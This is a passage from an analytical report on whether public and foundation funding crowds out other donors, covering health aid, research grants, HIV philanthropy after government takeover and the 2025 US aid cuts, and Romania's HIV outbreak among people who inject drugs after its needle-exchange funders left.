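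Whether a grant attracts or displaces other donations also depends on the grantee's age. According to De Wit and colleagues, the economist Garth Heutel found a stronger link between government grants and higher donations among younger charities. He attributes this to donors treating a grant as a sign of quality, which they need most when they have never heard of a charity. Early money can also cover fixed costs that no single donor would pay. Andreoni mentions a rule of thumb among fundraisers that a campaign for a new building should secure about 30% of its target from a few large donors before going public, so that everyone else knows it will go ahead. Both mechanisms weaken as an organisation becomes established, so a foundation whose first grant to a clinic network crowded money in could find that its tenth crowds money out.

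New public money may also lead donors to switch causes without changing how much they give. ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, reports that the level of government spending did not affect the total amount people gave. But in countries that spent more on health and social protection, more people supported the environment, international aid and culture. A health funder in such a country might see other donors leave and call it crowding out, while those donors would see themselves as moving to causes where the state does less.

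### Health aid and domestic budgets

The best-known evidence of outside money displacing a government's own comes from foreign aid. Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Public financing of health in developing countries* that each dollar of health aid to a government reduced what that government spent on health from its own resources by between $0.43 and $1.14. At the upper end, aid would shrink the total health budget. Aid to non-governmental groups increased governments' own health spending. When donors fund clinics through the government's budget, a finance minister can move tax revenue to roads or debt, but that is harder to justify when the aid never enters the budget.

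In May 2012 Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid, of Stanford University, argued that outliers and questionable data had strongly influenced the finding, but they retracted their challenge within two months. They had said they used a model with fixed effects, which compares each country with itself over time, but their printed results came from a model without them. Batniji and Bendavid acknowledged in *Retraction* (2012) that the model they had meant to use gave an effect similar in size to the original. Whether an analysis finds displacement can depend on whether it compares each country with its own past or compares rich countries with poor ones.

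The two challengers responded with *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), which stressed that whether aid displaces domestic spending affects which countries receive aid and whether their governments handle it. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, including two members of the original team, called the evidence of displacement compelling in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (2013), but wanted better data and methods. Patenaude's *Do changes in development assistance for health crowd out domestic investment* (2019) criticized much of the research for still relying on standard regressions or fairly weak instruments, which struggle to separate cause from effect. For example, donors may send more aid to countries whose own health budgets are about to fall.

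More recent work finds an effect in the same direction as the original. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (2026) finds that aid passing through government budgets is associated with lower government health spending as a share of the economy. Patients in those countries also paid less out of pocket as a share of the economy, so some of the aid relieved households. For aid paid to governments, the direction of the effect now looks fairly certain, but its size is still uncertain. A foundation that plans to support a ministry should negotiate the ministry's own contribution before it pays.

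### Research funding

In science, public money seems to attract private money more often than it drives it away. *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* uses an instrumental variable to estimate that each extra federal dollar for the life sciences at American universities brought in another $0.33 from other sources. Other funders appear to treat a federal grant as a sign of quality, especially at lower-ranked universities. For the economy as a whole, an economist's article in the Cobb County Courier, *Federal R&D funding boosts productivity for the whole economy*, gives a coefficient of +0.20 for companies' research spending when the government spends another dollar on non-defence research.

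He was responding to a White House budget proposal to cut space technology programmes as "better suited to private sector" research. Such a cut is the government equivalent of a philanthropic funder leaving a field because others have entered it. If the coefficient also holds for cuts, a government that withdrew $1 billion to make room for companies would cause those companies to spend $200 million less.

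Neither figure transfers easily to a foundation. David and Hall (2000) argued that studies of public and private research money contradict each other partly because researchers ignore differences between the policies they examine. For example, a contract to build a satellite and a grant to a biology professor both count as research funding but have little else in common. Foundations are also much smaller than governments. According to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding*, foundations and other nonprofits supplied about 15% of the money for basic and applied research at American universities and nonprofit institutes in 2023. To replace a loss equal to 30% of the total, they would have to triple their giving. Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, told the magazine that philanthropies can fill small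 funding gaps but not large ones.

### Following the applicants who just missed

A foundation can repeat the British lottery study using its own application records. Before each round of decisions, staff score every application and mark the borderline ones. Two and five years later, they find out whether each project went ahead, how large it was and who paid for it.

Suppose 20 applicants who narrowly missed a foundation grant had asked for $100,000 each, and other funders later gave their projects $900,000 in total. Another 20 who narrowly succeeded received $2 million from the foundation and $300,000 from other funders. The foundation's $2 million therefore replaced about $600,000 of other money, a coefficient of −0.3, or about 30 cents for each foundation dollar. Staff who looked only at the rejected projects would have divided $900,000 by $2 million and put displacement at 45%, because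 they would have overlooked the $300,000 that other funders gave to the successful projects.

The comparison is fair only if luck decides the close cases, as it often does in research funding. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an analysis of 620 successful Australian grant applications, 59% of which would sometimes have failed with different reviewers.

This test can make a foundation look more necessary than it is, because rejection discourages people. Williams reported in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* that researchers who just missed an important early-career award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who just won it, partly because they applied less often. If a foundation closed its programme, it would reject nobody, and researchers might look harder for another funder.

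Staff can make the opposite error by generalizing from a few rejected projects to the foundation's whole portfolio. Other funders may have room for three rejected projects in a year but not for the fifty that the foundation supports. Missing answers also make the results look better than they are, since the applicants who reply to a survey or apply again tend to be the ones who did well. Staff should trace every applicant on the list through public records and record a dissolved charity as an outcome, not as missing data.

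### Asking funders and grantees

The cheapest test is to ask other funders what they would do if the foundation withdrew. General questions get polite but uninformative answers, so it helps to name the grantee, the amount and the year. Even then, a funder that wants the foundation to keep paying has a reason to say it could not step in, and one that hopes to lead the field may promise more than its trustees will approve. A ministry official may answer sincerely but be unable to commit next year's budget.

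Questions about past decisions are more reliable than hypothetical ones. A foundation can ask which proposals another funder turned down because someone else was already paying, and check the answer against the dates. It can also offer to pay half of a grant and see who supplies the rest, which shows what other funders do rather than what they say they would do. The British lottery programme similarly required charities with incomes of £5 million or more to find at least 25% of a project's cost themselves or from other sources. But some funders give because they like being matched, so the foundation can overestimate what they would pay if it left altogether.

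Grantees know best what other funding they could get, but they also have the strongest reason to understate it. A director who admits that the health ministry would probably pay weakens her own case for a grant. Funders can partly reduce this bias by asking for a list of recent applications and their outcomes, or by waiting to ask until the last grant is final and no answer can change it. Former grantees can be even franker, but funders can ask only those that have survived. A few directors will instead exaggerate their prospects because they think foundations prefer organisations with momentum.

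### Judging the last grants

Staff can also compare the ten weakest grants they approve each year. If these get worse while the foundation's budget stays the same, new funders may be taking the best applicants first. If the foundation has doubled its giving, the decline means it is running out of good grants to make.

Reviewers are poor at ranking proposals near the funding cutoff. Wang cites a review of 105 studies, which concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. Wang also describes how stimulus money briefly allowed a US health agency, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, to fund 165 grants that its ranking would normally have rejected. These grants showed no clear difference in citations per dollar from 458 that had met the usual standard. This suggests that reviewers' scores can fall without results getting worse, though it doesn't prove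 that the two groups were equally good.

Scores still have some use. In Wang's study of 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, those with the highest average scores later drew more citations than a random selection would have. A foundation can use scores to pick which marginal grants to follow, then judge those grants by their outcomes. It should also mix a few old applications in with the new ones without telling reviewers, because standards change as a field grows and a proposal that looked strong last year may look ordinary now.

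Even a perfect measure of a grant's quality wouldn't show whether it displaced another funder's money. A field that has just become popular attracts talented people, so a foundation's last grants may be better than its first. Those are also the grants other funders would most like to make.

### Tracking budgets and pay

A foundation that supplied 60% of a grantee's income five years ago and supplies 10% today has reason to ask whether its funding still matters. It can easily track its share in the grantee's annual accounts, but these do not show what each dollar pays for. The foundation's 10% may pay for scrutiny that the government will not fund, so the foundation also needs to ask for budgets broken down by activity.

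Funders should also record the grantee's fundraising costs. If these fall after a public grant arrives, the grantee may have stopped looking for donors, in which case low private giving is weak evidence that few donors exist. The figures can be unreliable, though. Andreoni and Payne found extreme or apparently mistaken entries in many charities' tax returns.

A foundation can find out whether companies are bidding away grantees' staff by recording what grantees pay for the same job each year, how long vacancies last and where people go when they leave. Pay can also rise because of inflation or because the grantee has begun to hire more experienced people, so it helps to compare it with pay for similar jobs in other fields. Long vacancies and departures give earlier warning than salaries, because a nonprofit that cannot match company pay may keep its pay scale and hire weaker candidates, which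 leaves its wage bill stable.

### Withdrawing in stages

The most direct test is for a foundation to cut some of its grants and see whether those grantees raise more money elsewhere. It might choose half of its grantees at random, cut their grants by a quarter and leave the rest alone. If the cuts total $500,000 and the affected grantees then raise $200,000 more from other sources than the others do, the coefficient is −0.4. No instrumental variable is necessary because the foundation chose at random whose grants to cut.

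Small cuts tend to make leaving look too easy. A grantee can cover a 25% cut from its reserves for a year, and other funders can replace a modest sum even if they could never replace the whole grant. A short trial can also make leaving look too hard, because finding new donors takes time. Charities' responses to cuts also vary by place. De Wit and colleagues describe studies in which American and Canadian charities raised more money themselves when government support fell, and a German study in which cuts set off a "starvation cycle", with each loss making it harder to raise more money.

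Announcing the cut can also distort the result. Other funders who know it is a trial may hold back in the hope that the foundation will restore the money. Those who think the foundation has lost faith in the grantee may leave too.

This test is also the only one that can do serious harm. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) found that American biomedical laboratories lost talent when their main grants lapsed before renewal. A grantee that loses its only epidemiologist in the trial year may not get her back when the foundation restores the grant. The foundation could reduce this risk by cutting only those grantees that seem able to cope, but then it would learn how the strongest ones respond and have to guess about the rest.

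## HIV philanthropy after governments took over

The history of HIV funding comes close to a trial in which funders cut grants at random, on a far larger scale than the few foundations that might ever run one could manage. Private funders paid for some of the first AIDS care in the United States, and governments then took over, first there and later in poorer countries. In 2025 the largest government donor cut its international HIV spending by almost a third, and other funders had to decide how much of the lost money they could replace.

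### The handover in the United States

Foundations were slow to respond to AIDS. They made their first five grants in 1983, two years after the first reported cases, according to *Looking Back, Forging Ahead*, a history from the grantmakers' network Funders Concerned About AIDS (FCAA). Those grants totaled $216,000. Eighty-five private funders had given a total of $18 million by 1987.

Activists and local groups in San Francisco had meanwhile worked out how to care for most AIDS patients outside hospital. A case manager arranged each patient's medical care and social support, and volunteers did much of the work. The yearly cost of caring for a patient there fell from $150,000 to $40,000, and some researchers credited the volunteers, according to the National Research Council's *The Social Impact of AIDS in the United States* (1993). The volunteers came from a fairly affluent and well-organised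 gay community, and nobody knew whether the approach would work in cities without one, or for people who injected drugs.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder, gave $17.2 million to 11 communities between 1986 and 1990 through its AIDS Health Services Program, according to the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). The main parts of each project were a consortium of local agencies that planned services together and a case manager for every client.

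HRSA began its own demonstration grants in 1986, with $15.3 million for four cities, New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Miami. By 1990 it had 24 grantees, though funding had grown by only 7%. Shelia McCarthy, who helped launch the federal programme, said the foundation's work helped HRSA's grantees learn faster and use their money more efficiently. The foundation was therefore never the only large funder of this approach, and its grants probably did more to improve the federal effort than to cause it.

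In 1990 Congress passed the Ryan White CARE Act. HRSA traces the part of the Act that funds the worst-affected cities to both the foundation's programme and HRSA's own grants. To receive the money, a city had to set up a planning council of local interests to decide how to spend it, much as the foundation's consortia had done. The Act also paid for case management and included a fund for testing new models of care, so the government took over some of the foundation's experimental role along with the services.

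Some of the programme's lessons spread through the people involved in it. June Osborn, a virologist, chaired both the foundation's advisory committee for the programme and the National Commission on AIDS. She told Sirica (1990), in *June Osborn, MD*, that the programme had taught her about the most important issues in the epidemic. She thought its main lesson was that communities differed so much that a single national design could mislead.

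### What the evaluators found

The foundation gave Brown University $95,000 to study the programme, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *From the archives* (2020). Vincent Mor, who led the evaluation, reports some of the results in *Developing Indicators of Access to Care*. Only 21% of some 14,000 clients had full-time jobs when they joined, and only half of those workers had private insurance. Half of the unemployed clients had no insurance of any kind. Among clients who had private insurance when they learned they had HIV, 37% had lost it within three to six months.

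His team also visited public clinics in cities with and without the programme. In both groups of cities, patients who had no symptoms yet typically waited six months or more for care. Case managers could help patients find their way through the system, but they could not add appointments. This is some of the best evidence for a government takeover, because there were too few clinics and too little insurance, and no foundation could supply enough of either for the whole country.

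The evaluation provided less evidence about whether the model worked, because it followed the programme's own clients rather than a cross-section of people with HIV in each city. When Mor wrote, Congress had already adopted the experiment's main features in the Act, but his team was still examining whether the consortia and case management had succeeded in joining up services.

Congress had other reasons to act. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Financing and Delivery of HIV/AIDS Care* (2005) says that testimony from patients, their families, hospital administrators and overwhelmed city and state officials convinced members of both chambers. The foundation had not proved that its model worked, but it had helped build local organisations that could spend emergency money as soon as it arrived. Those organisations may have mattered more to the handover than the evaluation did.

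The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's programme, and the funding it provided for care in those cities, ended in the year the Act passed. That does not necessarily mean the foundation stopped working on AIDS. A chapter on its AIDS work in *To Improve Health and Health Care*, the foundation's series about its own programmes, is subtitled "Behind the Curve But Leading the Way".

By 2005 the public programme cost about $2 billion a year, more than a hundred times what the foundation had spent in five years. The law authorising it lapsed in 2013, but Congress has kept funding it, and more than half of all Americans diagnosed with HIV use its services each year, according to the *Ryan White HIV/AIDS Program Issue Brief* from ASPE, the health department's policy office. A foundation that had kept paying for the same services after 1990 would have added very little.

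### What federal money would not buy

Public money did not cover all HIV work. Drug users can catch HIV by sharing needles, and programmes that give them clean ones reduce the risk, but Congress barred federal funding for them. The Washington AIDS Partnership, a group of local funders, set up a working group on access to syringes in 1998, according to its *Changing the Course of an Epidemic* (2024). Congress also banned needle exchange in the District of Columbia, and lifted that ban in 2007.

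In 2004 the Levi Strauss Foundation, the Elton John AIDS Foundation and others created the Syringe Access Fund, which by 2012 had invested more than $10 million in needle exchanges and in campaigns to change government policy on them. The federal government lifted its national ban on funding exchanges in 2009 but had reinstated it by 2012. In between, a funder might reasonably have concluded that the job was done.

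Private money also influenced how the government organised its work. In 2007 the Open Society Foundations backed a plan for a national AIDS strategy, and two other funders helped pay for a coalition to promote it. Both main presidential candidates promised a strategy in 2008, and the Obama administration published one in 2010. The campaign was not the only cause, but federal care programmes do not pay for this kind of work.

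### Private funders after the Global Fund and PEPFAR

Outside the United States, the largest private HIV funder entered the field only shortly before governments did. American philanthropic giving for HIV rose from $76 million in 1999 to at least $312 million in 2000, mainly because of the Gates Foundation. Gates supplied 52% of the 2000 total, according to FCAA's *Celebrating the 20th edition of Philanthropic Support to Address HIV and AIDS* (2023).

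Two much larger sources of funding followed. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools money from many donors, began work in 2002. The next year President Bush announced the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, or PEPFAR, with $15 billion over five years.

American philanthropies committed 12% less to HIV in 2004 than in 2003, according to FCAA's *Resource Tracking 2004*, but the whole fall came from Gates, whose commitments dropped from about $204 million to $119 million. Other funders committed 20% more, which suggests that the new public money did not quickly crowd out private giving. The drop at Gates is weak evidence of a retreat, because a commitment counts in the year a funder makes it, and one large multi-year grant can make the following year's total look low. Total commitments soon grew again, mostly because of Gates.

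American funders also followed governments abroad. They sent about 16% of their HIV grants outside the country in 2000 and 66% in 2005. Federal programmes already paid for most HIV care at home, so funders were changing their role in the cause rather than leaving it. The shift does not prove that government spending attracted private money, because alarm about the epidemic in Africa probably drove both.

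Between 2007 and 2010, at least 20 major funders turned away from HIV. The Ford Foundation, which had helped create the first national funding pool for AIDS in 1988, closed its Global HIV/AIDS Initiative in 2010. Government aid had grown steadily until 2008, so some of these funders may have believed that others were handling the problem. But the financial crisis also shrank many endowments in those years, and the totals don't show how many funders would have left without PEPFAR.

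The table shows how private giving changed. The early figures cover American funders only, and FCAA has changed its methods several times, so small differences between distant years mean little.

| Year | Private HIV funding | Coverage | Largest funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $216,000 | Five US grants | |
| 1996 | $59 million | US funders | |
| 2000 | At least $312 million | US funders | Gates, 52% |
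| 2010 | $459 million | US funders | Gates, 47% |
| 2021 | $692 million | 187 funders worldwide | Top two, 66% |
| 2023 | $722 million | Funders worldwide | |
| 2024 | $719 million | 604 funders worldwide | |

Total giving held up better than the number of large funders. In 2021 the top 20 funders supplied 92% of the money, according to FCAA's *Main Findings*. The Gates Foundation gave $220 million in 2012, according to Devex's *Top 10 philanthropic donors to global AIDS relief*, and $212 million in 2020. By then it was no longer the largest private funder. Gilead Sciences, which sells HIV drugs, gave $283 million that year, according to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV.

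With so few large funders, a change in one funder's giving can noticeably change the total. Gilead gave $43 million less in 2021 than in 2020, mostly because it had made an unusually large payment in 2020. The drop equaled about 6% of all private HIV funding. A drug company is also an awkward main funder for some work, such as campaigns to lower the price of the HIV drugs it sells.

### Funders who left and funders who changed the label

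A fall in the number of HIV funders does not show how many have stopped helping people with HIV. FCAA (2023) gives several reasons a funder might disappear from its lists. Some foundations closed, and some stopped submitting grant records. Others moved to broader fields such as global health, maternal health or LGBTQ rights, and often still reached people with HIV without thinking of themselves as HIV funders.

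FCAA exists to keep grantmakers involved, so it has an interest in claiming such funders as its own, but the distinction still matters. Suppose a foundation folds a $1 million HIV clinic grant into a maternal health programme and the clinic keeps the same nurses. The recorded total for HIV may fall without patients noticing any change. Another foundation might make the same change but leave the clinic's patients who use drugs to find care elsewhere. The two foundations would look the same in a list of funders, and telling them apart would require the grantees' budgets.

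FCAA leaves private gifts to the Global Fund out of its totals, so a foundation that ended its own HIV grants and gave the same money to the Global Fund would also wrongly appear to have stopped funding HIV work.

Apparent arrivals of new funders can also be misleading. The newest edition of FCAA's *Philanthropy's Response to HIV and AIDS* (2026) covers 604 funders, more than three times as many as in 2021. It draws on grant lists, websites, tax returns and two databases, and includes part of the value of some grants that only partly concern HIV. FCAA probably found or counted many small funders that it had previously missed, because the arrival of 417 new funders should have sharply increased the number of grants. That number rose only from just over 5,600 to 5,930, and total giving rose by only 4% before inflation.

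The mix of grants changed more than the total. FCAA reports that in 2024 advocacy funding fell by $7 million, or 5%. Money for PrEP, the drugs that protect people from catching HIV, fell by 14%, and general operating support fell by 32%. Funding for the groups most exposed to HIV, including sex workers, transgender people and people who use drugs, rose by 23%. Private funders did not abandon prevention as a whole. However, the fall in general operating support left grantees less free to move money around when an emergency arrived soon afterwards.

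### The 2025 cuts

In January 2025 the new US administration froze foreign aid and ordered existing projects to stop work. It later cancelled many of them and closed the US Agency for International Development, which had run much of the country's aid. Donor governments' HIV funding for poorer countries fell from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $6.2 billion in 2025, the lowest since 2007, according to *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, from the health policy research organisation KFF. US funding fell by $2.1 billion, and other governments' funding stayed at about $1.6 billion.

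The yearly figures may understate how sudden the change was. Most of the US total covers the fiscal year that began in October 2024, so it includes more than three months of payments from before the freeze.

Governments other than the US had been withdrawing for much longer. They gave $3.2 billion in 2011 and half that in 2025, and cut the aid they sent directly to countries by 78%. As they gave less, the field came to depend on the US, whose share of government funding rose from 59% in 2011 to 74% in 2025, according to KFF. The 2025 figure already reflects the American cuts. In 2024 the US share was about 81%, so the field had depended on the US even more than KFF's comparison suggests.

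Congress kept approving money for the international HIV programme at steady levels, but the administration spent less of it, which accounts for most of this reduction. Some of the unspent money could still reach clinics, though the administration plans to give countries about $7.3 billion less over the next five years than over the previous five. The domestic programme, by contrast, kept its money even after its legal authority expired. Funders judging whether public money will last therefore need to watch payments as well as laws and budgets.

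The US funding limit for the Global Fund showed a similar weakness. American law limits the US to 33% of all contributions to the fund, so when the limit applies, every $2 from other donors allows about $1 more from the US. This gives other donors a good reason to contribute, but the incentive failed for some payments in 2025, when the US held back money that other donors had already matched.

### Which services lost most

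KFF's figures cover the money governments pay out and do not show which services closed. The early evidence on services comes mostly from the organisations that lost funding. The previous edition of FCAA's *Philanthropy's Response to HIV and AIDS* (2025) cites a February 2025 survey of groups involved in HIV care, in which 95% said the American measures had directly affected them. It adds that programmes for the most exposed groups seemed to be the worst affected. In Côte d'Ivoire, some organisations estimated that up to 70% of the people they served could lose access to PrEP, HIV testing and monitoring.

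Alarmed grantees made these estimates within weeks of the freeze, and they described what might happen as well as what already had. The estimates are enough to show where the danger lay, but they came too early to measure how many people lost care or caught HIV as a result. The pattern is plausible, because a government that must save money will usually protect treatment for existing patients before outreach to people it does not want to be seen helping.

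Some of the damage would last even if the money returned. FCAA warned that restaffing clinics and getting patients back onto treatment would take enormous effort. Coordination also suffered. Government funding for UNAIDS, the United Nations programme that tracks the epidemic and leads the international response, fell by 65%, from $169 million to $60 million, partly because the Netherlands had paid its 2025 contribution a year early.

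### Whether private funders filled the gap

Private funders could not have replaced most of the money lost to the American government's cut, which was almost three times as large as all private HIV funding in 2024. They spent roughly $320 million in the United States that year, and sending all of it abroad would have replaced about 15% of the loss. Other governments would have had to more than double their funding to replace the full amount.

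By early 2025 several foundations had started emergency funds for their grantees, but FCAA's newest totals stop at 2024, so the total size of the private response is unknown. It was clearly too small to restore the field's budget, because UNAIDS estimates that HIV funding from all sources, including private donors and affected countries, fell by 18% in 2025 to $17.6 billion.

Some new private HIV funding is going to places other than the countries that lost American aid. The Merck Foundation's *US HIV Initiative Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $20 million over five years for HIV care in poor American communities, which may be a good use of the money. Private HIV funding already favoured richer regions. In 2024 it came to about $145 for each person living with HIV in North America and western and central Europe, and $8 in eastern and southern Africa, where the most people with HIV live.

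### Whether foundations were right to leave treatment

The scale of HIV treatment is a good reason to leave it to governments. People with HIV need drugs for life, so a foundation that pays for them this year has to find the same amount next year. FCAA, which has reason to stress what private funders can do, says public money typically makes up 98% of the global response and credits PEPFAR with saving 26 million lives. Foundations could not have matched that even if they had all stayed. If they had paid for treatment through health ministries, some of their money might also have replaced the ministries' own spending, as other health aid has.

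Critics reply that foundations withdrew from more than treatment. As they turned to other causes, outreach, prevention and advocacy came to rely on American money and had few other supporters when it stopped. In eastern Europe and central Asia, for example, private funders gave only $7 per person living with HIV in 2023, and many people there relied on US-funded services. Romania's needle exchanges are an earlier example of what can happen to such services when their outside funders leave.

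The critics are right about the danger but blame foundations too much. Governments other than the United States cut their yearly HIV funding by about $1.6 billion after 2011, more than twice what all private funders gave in 2024. Those cuts did far more than foundations did to leave the field dependent on the United States. Private funders also kept supporting advocacy, giving a record $150 million for it in 2021 and almost the same amount in 2023.

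Foundations that left HIV philanthropy may have been right to stop funding treatment, but they had a stronger case for funding advocacy. American philanthropies gave 7% less for HIV in 2010 than in 2009, a fall of about $35 million. Spending that money on treatment would have covered less than 2% of the US government's cut in 2025. Spending it on advocacy, which governments seldom pay for, would have increased private funding for advocacy by almost a quarter.

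More advocacy would not necessarily have prevented the cuts, since advocates already had Congress on their side and the administration still spent less. Advocates might have done more good in the countries that received the aid, by pressing governments there to take over outreach and prevention while American money was still plentiful. That work would have been slow, and some governments would have refused, especially where the services were for drug users or gay men. Where a government was never going to pay, private funders could have kept a few of those services open themselves for far less than the cost of treatment. They had more than a decade of warning as the American share of funding grew.

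## Needle exchange in Romania after its funders left

Romania lost most of its foreign money for HIV prevention in 2010, fifteen years before the American cuts. The loss fell hardest on needle exchanges, which foreign donors had paid for from the start. Nearly all the exchanges were in Bucharest, the capital. Within two years the city had an HIV outbreak among people who inject drugs.

### Who paid and when they stopped

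The Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network that George Soros founded, piloted needle exchange in Romania. A charity called the Romanian Association Against AIDS (ARAS) did much of the work. It began by handing out syringes from backpacks, its project manager Nicoleta Dascalu told Lazarus in *Adaptation and reinvention*. The Global Fund then became the main funder. Its HIV agreements with Romania, worth $37.7 million, ran from June 2003 to June 2010, according to IDPC's *The impact of transition from Global Fund Support to governmental funding* (2016).

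Sources disagree about when Open Society left. Open Society Foundations' *For Funders, a Responsible Exit Is an Elusive Ideal* says that the Global Fund seemed likely to sustain the exchanges, did so for five years and stopped in 2010, which implies a handover around 2005. But TIME's *Eve of an HIV Epidemic in Romania*, published in 2010, reported that Open Society, UNICEF and the Global Fund had all withdrawn their HIV funding since June of that year. Both accounts could be true if Open Society stopped funding the exchanges first and its other HIV work later, but neither gives the date of its last grant. If it left around 2005, it handed the exchanges to a much richer funder, which was a reasonable decision at the time, but if it left in 2010, it withdrew at about the same time as that funder.

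Romania's rising income was only part of the reason the Global Fund left. Eurasian Harm Reduction Association's *The impact of the Global Fund's Eligibility Policy* explains that from 2007 an upper-middle-income country could get HIV money only if it had a high burden of disease and was on the OECD's list of countries eligible for aid. The list excludes members of the European Union, which Romania joined in 2007. It was therefore foreseeable that year that the money would probably end with the current grant. Only about 1% of people who injected drugs in Romania had HIV, which TIME credited largely to the exchanges, so their success had also made the country look safe to leave.

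By 2013 the outbreak had raised Romania's burden of disease, but its EU membership still made it ineligible for Global Fund grants. One exception, the "NGO rule", let charities apply where political barriers kept services from the people most at risk. Romanian charities applied that year, but the Global Fund refused because it attributed the lack of services to a lack of money or political will, not political barriers. The charities might have had a stronger case if their government had banned needle exchange rather than allowing it but not funding it. The Global Fund (2026) now gives earlier notice of some exits, warning that its 2026–2028 allocation will be the last for certain countries with higher incomes and less disease.

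### Syringes and infections

The number of charities running needle exchanges fell from six in 2009 to two in 2012. In surveys of people who inject drugs in Bucharest, the share who had used an exchange fell from 76% to 49% in one year, according to *HIV in injecting drug users in the EU/EEA* (2011), a joint assessment by the EU's drug-monitoring agency (EMCDDA) and disease-control agency (ECDC).

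| Year | Syringes distributed | Syringes per injector in Bucharest | New HIV diagnoses among injectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1.7 million | 97 | 3 to 5 |
| 2010 | 965,000 | 53 | 12 |
| 2011 | 895,000 | 46 | 129 |
| 2012 | 1 million | 52 | 231 |

The agencies consider 100 syringes per injector a year low and 200 reasonably high, so Romania fell short even in its best year.

*Stop the Spread of HIV in Romania*, by Simionov and Sarosi, gives the figure of 231 diagnoses, citing the EU drug agency. ECDC and EMCDDA's *Roundtable on the HIV situation among people who inject drugs in Romania* (2013) gives a later count of 255 for 2012. Counts for other years also vary slightly, but all the counts show the same steep rise. They probably differ because some include people who already had AIDS when doctors diagnosed their HIV.

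### Why the prevalence figures disagree

Estimates of prevalence, the share of people who inject drugs who have HIV, vary far more. IDPC gives 1.1% for 2009, 6.9% for 2012 and 53% for 2013. These figures come from different groups of people, and the last appears to be misdated, so they do not show that prevalence rose almost eightfold from 2012 to 2013.

| Year | HIV prevalence | People tested |
|---|---|---|
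| 2010 | 1.1% | Survey of people who inject drugs in Bucharest |
| 2010 | 4.2% | People entering drug treatment nationally |
| 2011 | 5% | People tested by one charity in Bucharest |
| 2011 | 11.6% | People entering drug treatment nationally |
| 2012 | 24.9% | People entering opioid substitution treatment in Bucharest |
| 2012 | 53.3% | Survey of 417 people who inject drugs in Bucharest |
| 2013 | 81.2% | Patients who inject drugs at one Bucharest infectious-disease hospital |

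The 1.1% and the 53% both come from surveys in which participants recruit people they know. This method reaches people who avoid clinics, but if recruitment passes through a group that shares needles, the sample will include too many infected people. IDPC does not say whom the 6.9% describes, and that figure matches neither of the others for 2012.

The survey's 53% is hard to reconcile with the number of diagnoses. Officials thought that about 19,000 people injected drugs in Bucharest, so a prevalence of 53% would mean some 10,000 infections, but doctors diagnosed fewer than 400 injectors in 2011 and 2012 combined. Many infections certainly went unnoticed, since public health facilities tested only 49 injectors in 2011. Even so, the survey probably overstated prevalence. The figures for people entering treatment show the trend better because they cover roughly similar people each year, though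 the 2012 figure is for Bucharest only.

### Whether the exit caused the outbreak

The funders' exit almost certainly caused most of the fall in the number of syringes handed out. The charities had relied entirely on foreign donors, and most closed their exchanges when the money stopped. Distribution also fell in Tijuana, Mexico. *Evaluating the impact of global fund withdrawal* found that a programme there handed out 55,920 syringes in 2012 with Global Fund support and 10,700 in a later period without it.

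It is harder to show that the fall in syringes caused the outbreak. *When Global Fund support ends* (Oberth, 2016) says that research has directly linked the two. The European agencies found that they coincided but said that "any causal association is difficult to prove".

They also named a change in the drugs people injected as a possible contributor. In 2009, 97% of those surveyed in Bucharest mainly injected heroin. A year later 67% did, and 31% mainly injected stimulants, mostly synthetic ones that shops could then sell legally. This change increased the need for syringes while the supply was falling. People injected stimulants 6 to 10 times a day, compared with 3 to 5 times for heroin, according to Botescu, Abagiu and colleagues in *HIV/AIDS among injecting drug users in Romania*.

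A rough calculation suggests that the loss of syringes contributed more to the shortage than the shift toward stimulants, at least in 2010. If people injected heroin four times a day and stimulants eight times, the exchanges supplied about one syringe for every 15 injections in 2009. The shift in drugs alone would have reduced this to one for every 20, and the fall in supply alone to one for every 28. Together they reduced it to one for every 36. The calculation leaves out syringes from pharmacies and cannot show how many infections the shortage caused.

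Some of the danger also predated the funders' exit. Of the first 62 people diagnosed in 2011, 13 already had AIDS, which usually takes years to develop, so they had probably caught HIV while the exchanges still had money. Hepatitis C, which also spreads through shared needles, had been rising among people entering drug treatment since 2007. Botescu and colleagues suggest that needle sharing increased for several years before it became frequent enough for HIV to spread rapidly. If so, the loss of syringes may have pushed sharing, which was already increasing, to that level.

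Greece had a similar outbreak in the same year without a comparable exit by funders. It had recorded 9 to 16 HIV cases a year among people who inject drugs, then 190 in the first ten months of 2011. Its services had been poor for years. *High-risk behaviors and their association with awareness of HIV status* reports that Greek programmes gave out fewer than 20 syringes per injector a year before 2011. Yet HIV had stayed rare among Greek injectors for a decade, so a lack of syringes alone was not enough to start an outbreak. *30 Years on Selected Issues in the Prevention of HIV* points to the recession, which increased homelessness and needle sharing.

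More stimulant use did not always lead to an outbreak either. Hungary also reported a notable rise in people injecting mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant, and supplied only 69 syringes per injector, but the agencies found no rise in HIV there. That may have been luck, because HIV can spread among injectors only after it reaches them. Romania already had thousands of young adults who had caught HIV as children in the late 1980s. Some may have passed it to people who injected drugs, though the ages of the new cases do not clearly support this.

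Greece also shows what a faster response might have done in Romania. Athens expanded drug treatment and syringe distribution and ran a large testing programme. *Could the 2010 HIV outbreak in Athens, Greece have been prevented?* estimates that new infections there fell from 600 in 2012 to 70 in 2013. Romania still recorded 238 new diagnoses among injectors in 2013 and 149 in 2015. The Greek figures are modelled infections and the Romanian ones are recorded diagnoses, but the contrast is large. The funders' exit probably did not start Romania's outbreak by itself, but it probably made it worse and left few organisations able to respond.

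### Why the government paid for treatment

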